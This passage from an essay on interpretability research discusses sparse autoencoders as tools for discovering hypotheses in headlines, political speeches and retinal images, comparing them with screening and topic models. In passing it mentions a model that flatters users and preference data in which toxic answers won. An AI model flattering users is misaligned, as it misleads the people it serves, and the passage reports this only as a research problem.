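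Confounding is less of a problem for the headlines, because Upworthy showed visitors one of several headlines for the same article at random. Neither the subject of the article nor the kind of visitor therefore explains why one headline did better. But the experiment randomised whole headlines, not single concepts, and headlines that mention shock may also be longer or vaguer than the alternatives. To isolate the effect of mentioning shock, an editor would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in that respect.

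The language model that marks the concepts could introduce its own errors. It may infer from other clues that a speech is by a Democrat and then be more likely to mark it as criticising tax breaks for the wealthy. Human readers who do not know the speaker's party could check a sample.

### Is plain screening just as good?

Researchers could skip the network and test a long list of ordinary measurements, as Yamashita and others had already done for retinal photographs. Delavari and colleagues report that the earlier team compared about 40 measurements between men and women, and that the significant ones together predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy. They object that the team used one dataset and did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the 40 measurements truly differed between men and women, about two would still appear significant by chance at a 5% threshold.

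But that screening had found differences in the vessels and around the optic disc, where all five later findings lie. Delavari and colleagues also object that nobody knows whether a network uses the measurements from the screening. The same doubt applies to their own five findings, since a difference between men and women is not evidence that the network relied on it. They did not report screening the same photographs, so their study can't show that the network led them to anything a good list of measurements would have missed. A later study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

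The speeches allow a more direct comparison because economists had already published 300 phrases that mark Republican and Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUROC to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model reached an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70.

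This is good evidence that the latents added something to the phrases, but the phrases were at a disadvantage. The team had cut the speeches into pieces of at most ten sentences, so most of the 300 phrases will not occur in a given piece. A language model also judged the concepts by meaning, while a program only counted the phrases. BERTopic is a fairer comparison because its topics went through the same language model, and it produced 23 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 from the latents.

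On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, whereas NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70. BERTopic was cheaper than both.

A search through latents can be combined with screening. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses latents from an SAE trained on other texts as a ready-made list of concepts, and combines the list with statistical testing on the same large scale. The list is most useful for images and text, where nobody has a complete set of measurements to screen, and much less useful for data like the knot measurements.

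A shorter list with a higher share of real patterns can still yield fewer of them. Suppose latents yield 100 candidates, of which 20 are real, 40 are tied to a confounder and 40 are empty. After one test and a check in a second cohort without the confounder, about 13 real patterns remain, making up 88% of the survivors. Screening all 1,000 candidates left 32 real patterns, with a slightly lower share of 84%. The shorter list is better if each test is expensive, or if it contains patterns missing from the long one. The most useful comparison would run both searches on the same data and count the survivors in a cohort with different confounders, but none of these studies did this.

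### Known and unknown concepts

Some researchers had become sceptical of SAEs by 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an SAE's latents as input did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In another large test, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE, and prompting and further training steered a model better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority.

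*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), written by the group that developed HypotheSAEs, argues in reply that all these tests used concepts somebody had named beforehand. An SAE's reconstruction loses information, so an ordinary classifier detects a known concept better. But an SAE can list concepts that nobody thought to ask about, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

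They also argue that mistakes matter less in discovery. A latent for protest that misses half the headlines about protest is a poor detector, but it can still give researchers the idea to look for protest in the headlines directly and test whether mentioning it attracts clicks.

Other groups have used SAEs in this way to compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated hypotheses about how models' answers differ. One was that Grok-4 asks for additional context far more often than GPT-5 does. Peng and colleagues also cite their own finding that toxic answers often won in data where people chose between two answers from a model.

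Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the most important problems may involve known concepts, as when a company wants its model to stop flattering users. They reply that many fields also need to discover unknown concepts. The second is that the distinction is too sharp, since SAEs may still improve at detection and steering. They accept this and mention some encouraging results.

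A more serious weakness in their argument is that a later test can reject a bad hypothesis but cannot recover a pattern that the SAE left in its error term. The poor results on detection are therefore relevant to discovery.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense, for any concept that a researcher could not have named in advance as the answer to her question. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but the finding that it predicts clicks is new. Such a finding can be a discovery if the link holds elsewhere. Looking for such links is a more modest aim than looking for a texture in lung tissue that no doctor has a word for, and it suits a method that names latents with a language model much better.
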